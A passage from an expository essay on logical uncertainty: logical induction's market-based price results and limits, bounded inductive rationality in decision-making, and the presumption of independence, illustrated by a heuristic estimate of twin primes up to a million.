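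The more surprising results concern prices at a finite time. Suppose an efficient program writes down one theorem after another, without proofs. For every n beyond some point, the price of the nth theorem must be close to $1 by day n, even if its proof will not appear for a trillion years. Otherwise, a trader could buy an underpriced theorem, wait for the theorem-prover to list it, and buy another.

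For example, a slow computer program might output 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although no general proof of this exists. For each input, the sentence "the output is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program. These sentences are easy to write down, so their prices approach $1 long before anyone could run the program on the later inputs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after verifying enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims, could reasonably trust the next one before checking it.

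The prices of the three claims "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" must add up to about $1 on the day in question, but none of them has to be near $0 or $1. The prices can also satisfy more complicated relationships. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, and an efficient program can list the groups, the seven prices eventually add up to about $3, even if nobody can tell which three sentences are true.

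When no better pattern is available, the prices approach the frequency of true sentences. For example, the nth sentence might claim that the digit of π at a certain position is a 7, with the position growing so fast that nobody could compute the digit by day n. If there is no efficient way to select digits that are 7 more often than others, even by looking at the market's prices, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. This resembles the general form of the Benford test. As with first digits, it is plausible but unproven that no efficient method does better.

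Comparing probabilities with frequencies can be misleading when sentences are connected. Suppose the first sentence depends on whether one hard-to-predict digit is even, the next 10 all depend on a second digit, the next 100 on a third, the next 1,000 on a fourth, and so on. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 0.5. If the group of 1,000 turns out to be true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the following group of 10,000 is false, at most 10% of the first 11,111 are. Her probabilities look badly calibrated both times, although they were as good as they could be. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove separately that logical inductors eventually give such sentences probabilities of about 0.5, again assuming that the digits are hard to predict.

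The market can also price sentences about its own prices. In one endless series of sentences, the nth is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. The prices in this series approach 80 cents, because a sentence priced clearly lower would be true and traders would buy it, while one priced clearly higher would be false and they would sell it. Each price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. In most other cases, today's price for a sentence matches the price that the market predicts for later, so it already includes any correction the market can predict.

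### Eventually, but when?

All these results are about the long run, and there is no general way to calculate how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable function gives, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price is always within that margin of $1. If there were such a function, we could use it to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no algorithm can do.

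1. We search for a proof of the sentence.
2. At the same time, we try smaller and smaller margins, and look for a day on which the price falls short of $1 by at least the margin, although the function says that a theorem's price would by then be closer.
3. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does.
4. If it is not a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough.

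We could therefore find out whether any given sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, which is impossible, as in the argument about the length of proofs.

The market is also slow to run, because it has to simulate a growing list of traders and search blindly for each day's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use, but they hope the idea will help others design efficient methods. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s is a similar case, since it is uncomputable but resembles useful methods that combine the forecasts of many experts. Garrabrant's group is mainly interested in artificial intelligence. They think reliable AI systems, which may have to reason about programs and about themselves, will be easier to design if researchers can compare practical shortcuts with an ideal they understand.

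"Logical Induction" also points out that the method does not select which questions to work on. Someone who wants to know whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes cannot direct the market's computation to that question. The engineer with one hour to decide about the bridge would get no help choosing between her calculation and her measurement.

The results for old evidence are mixed. Over time, the prices can reflect patterns in facts that the theorem-prover listed long ago, much as Mercury's orbit came to support general relativity. But the market finds patterns only by going through every efficient trader in turn, which does not explain how Einstein came up with the theory. Logical induction also gives no guarantee about questions such as what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. Before a proof arrives, the prices may support a sensible answer, but the limiting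 probability that the theorem is false is 0.

The main argument for logical induction is that many good properties follow from one criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the way a ban on Dutch books leads to the probability axioms, and conclude that the criterion captures part of what it means to reason well. The comparison is limited, because we can build a Dutch book against someone as soon as her credences are incoherent, whereas any finite record of credences, however foolish, could be the beginning of a logical inductor. We therefore cannot use the criterion to show that Mersenne reasoned badly or that Cole reasoned well, since each man's record of credences is finite.

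### Choosing without omniscience

Bounded inductive rationality applies a similar approach to choice. An agent faces an endless series of decisions and considers hypotheses that an efficient program could compute. Each hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. A rational agent tests every hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose recommendations bring the high rewards they predict.

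Suppose that each day she can take either $4 or a ticket that pays $10 if some remote digit of π is odd. Each ticket depends on a new digit, which she cannot compute. Two hypotheses recommend the ticket, but one predicts a return of $9 and the other $5. When she follows the first, she receives only about $5 on average, so she stops relying on it, though she must still test it from time to time. The second predicts the average return accurately, and that return is more than $4, so she comes to follow it. She values the ticket at $5, just as she would if it depended on a fair coin.

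The theory also covers cases where the world contains a prediction of the agent herself. Suppose someone simulates her reasoning and puts $10 in whichever of two boxes she will not choose. If she were omniscient and knew that she would choose the left box, she would know that the money was in the right one and choose it instead. A bounded agent avoids this contradiction because she doesn't have to know her choice before she makes it.

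Games raise the same problem, since each player may try to predict the others. The theory includes a folk theorem, a type of result about the patterns of play that can last when players meet repeatedly. This one describes the strategies that bounded agents can settle on. Like the market, these agents learn from repetition, so the theory is little help to Watson, who has to answer Moriarty's question once.

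### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often have to estimate the answer to a single question without a proof or a long record of similar cases. One common method is to treat two quantities as independent until they find an argument that the two are connected. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu called this the presumption of independence in 2022. Under this presumption, we estimate the average of a product XY by multiplying the averages of X and Y.

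One example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near N, about one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, about one number in (ln N)² would begin a twin pair. Summing this density up to a million gives an estimate of 6,247 pairs.

But n and n + 2 are not independent. If n is odd, so is n + 2. Independence would make both of them odd a quarter of the time, whereas they are both odd half the time, so we should double the estimate. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect:

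1. If the two numbers were independent, neither would be divisible by 3 with a frequency of 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9.
2. In fact, n and n + 2 can never both be divisible by 3. Out of every three consecutive values of n, one is itself divisible by 3 and another makes n + 2 divisible by 3.
3. So neither is divisible by 3 with a frequency of only 1/3.
4. We should therefore multiply the estimate by 1/3 ÷ 4/9, or 0.75.

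The same reasoning for any larger prime q gives a factor of q(q − 2)/(q − 1)². These factors approach 1 as q grows, and the product of all the corrections is about 1.32.

| Connections taken into account | Correction | Estimated twin pairs up to a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| By 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 9,370 |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 1.41 | 8,785 |
| By 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 1.37 | 8,541 |
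| By every prime | 1.32 | 8,248 |

The true number is 8,169, so the final estimate is within 1%. This gives good reason to expect that there are infinitely many twin primes, but the question remains open.

Gaifman observed that propositions connected only by long, unknown deductions behave as if they were independent. The presumption turns this into a rule for making estimates, and the table shows how an estimate should change as someone discovers the connections. The first correction is sound, but it moves the estimate further from the truth, from 1,922 pairs too few to 4,325 too many. Someone who wanted a high answer could therefore mislead people by presenting that correction and leaving out the rest.

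Christiano, Neyman and Xu looked for a general procedure that would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and return an estimate. They called this procedure a heuristic estimator, listed properties it should have, and found that no existing candidate had them all. Their main question was whether any procedure can accept the arguments that mathematicians find convincing, like those about twin primes, without also accepting spurious ones.
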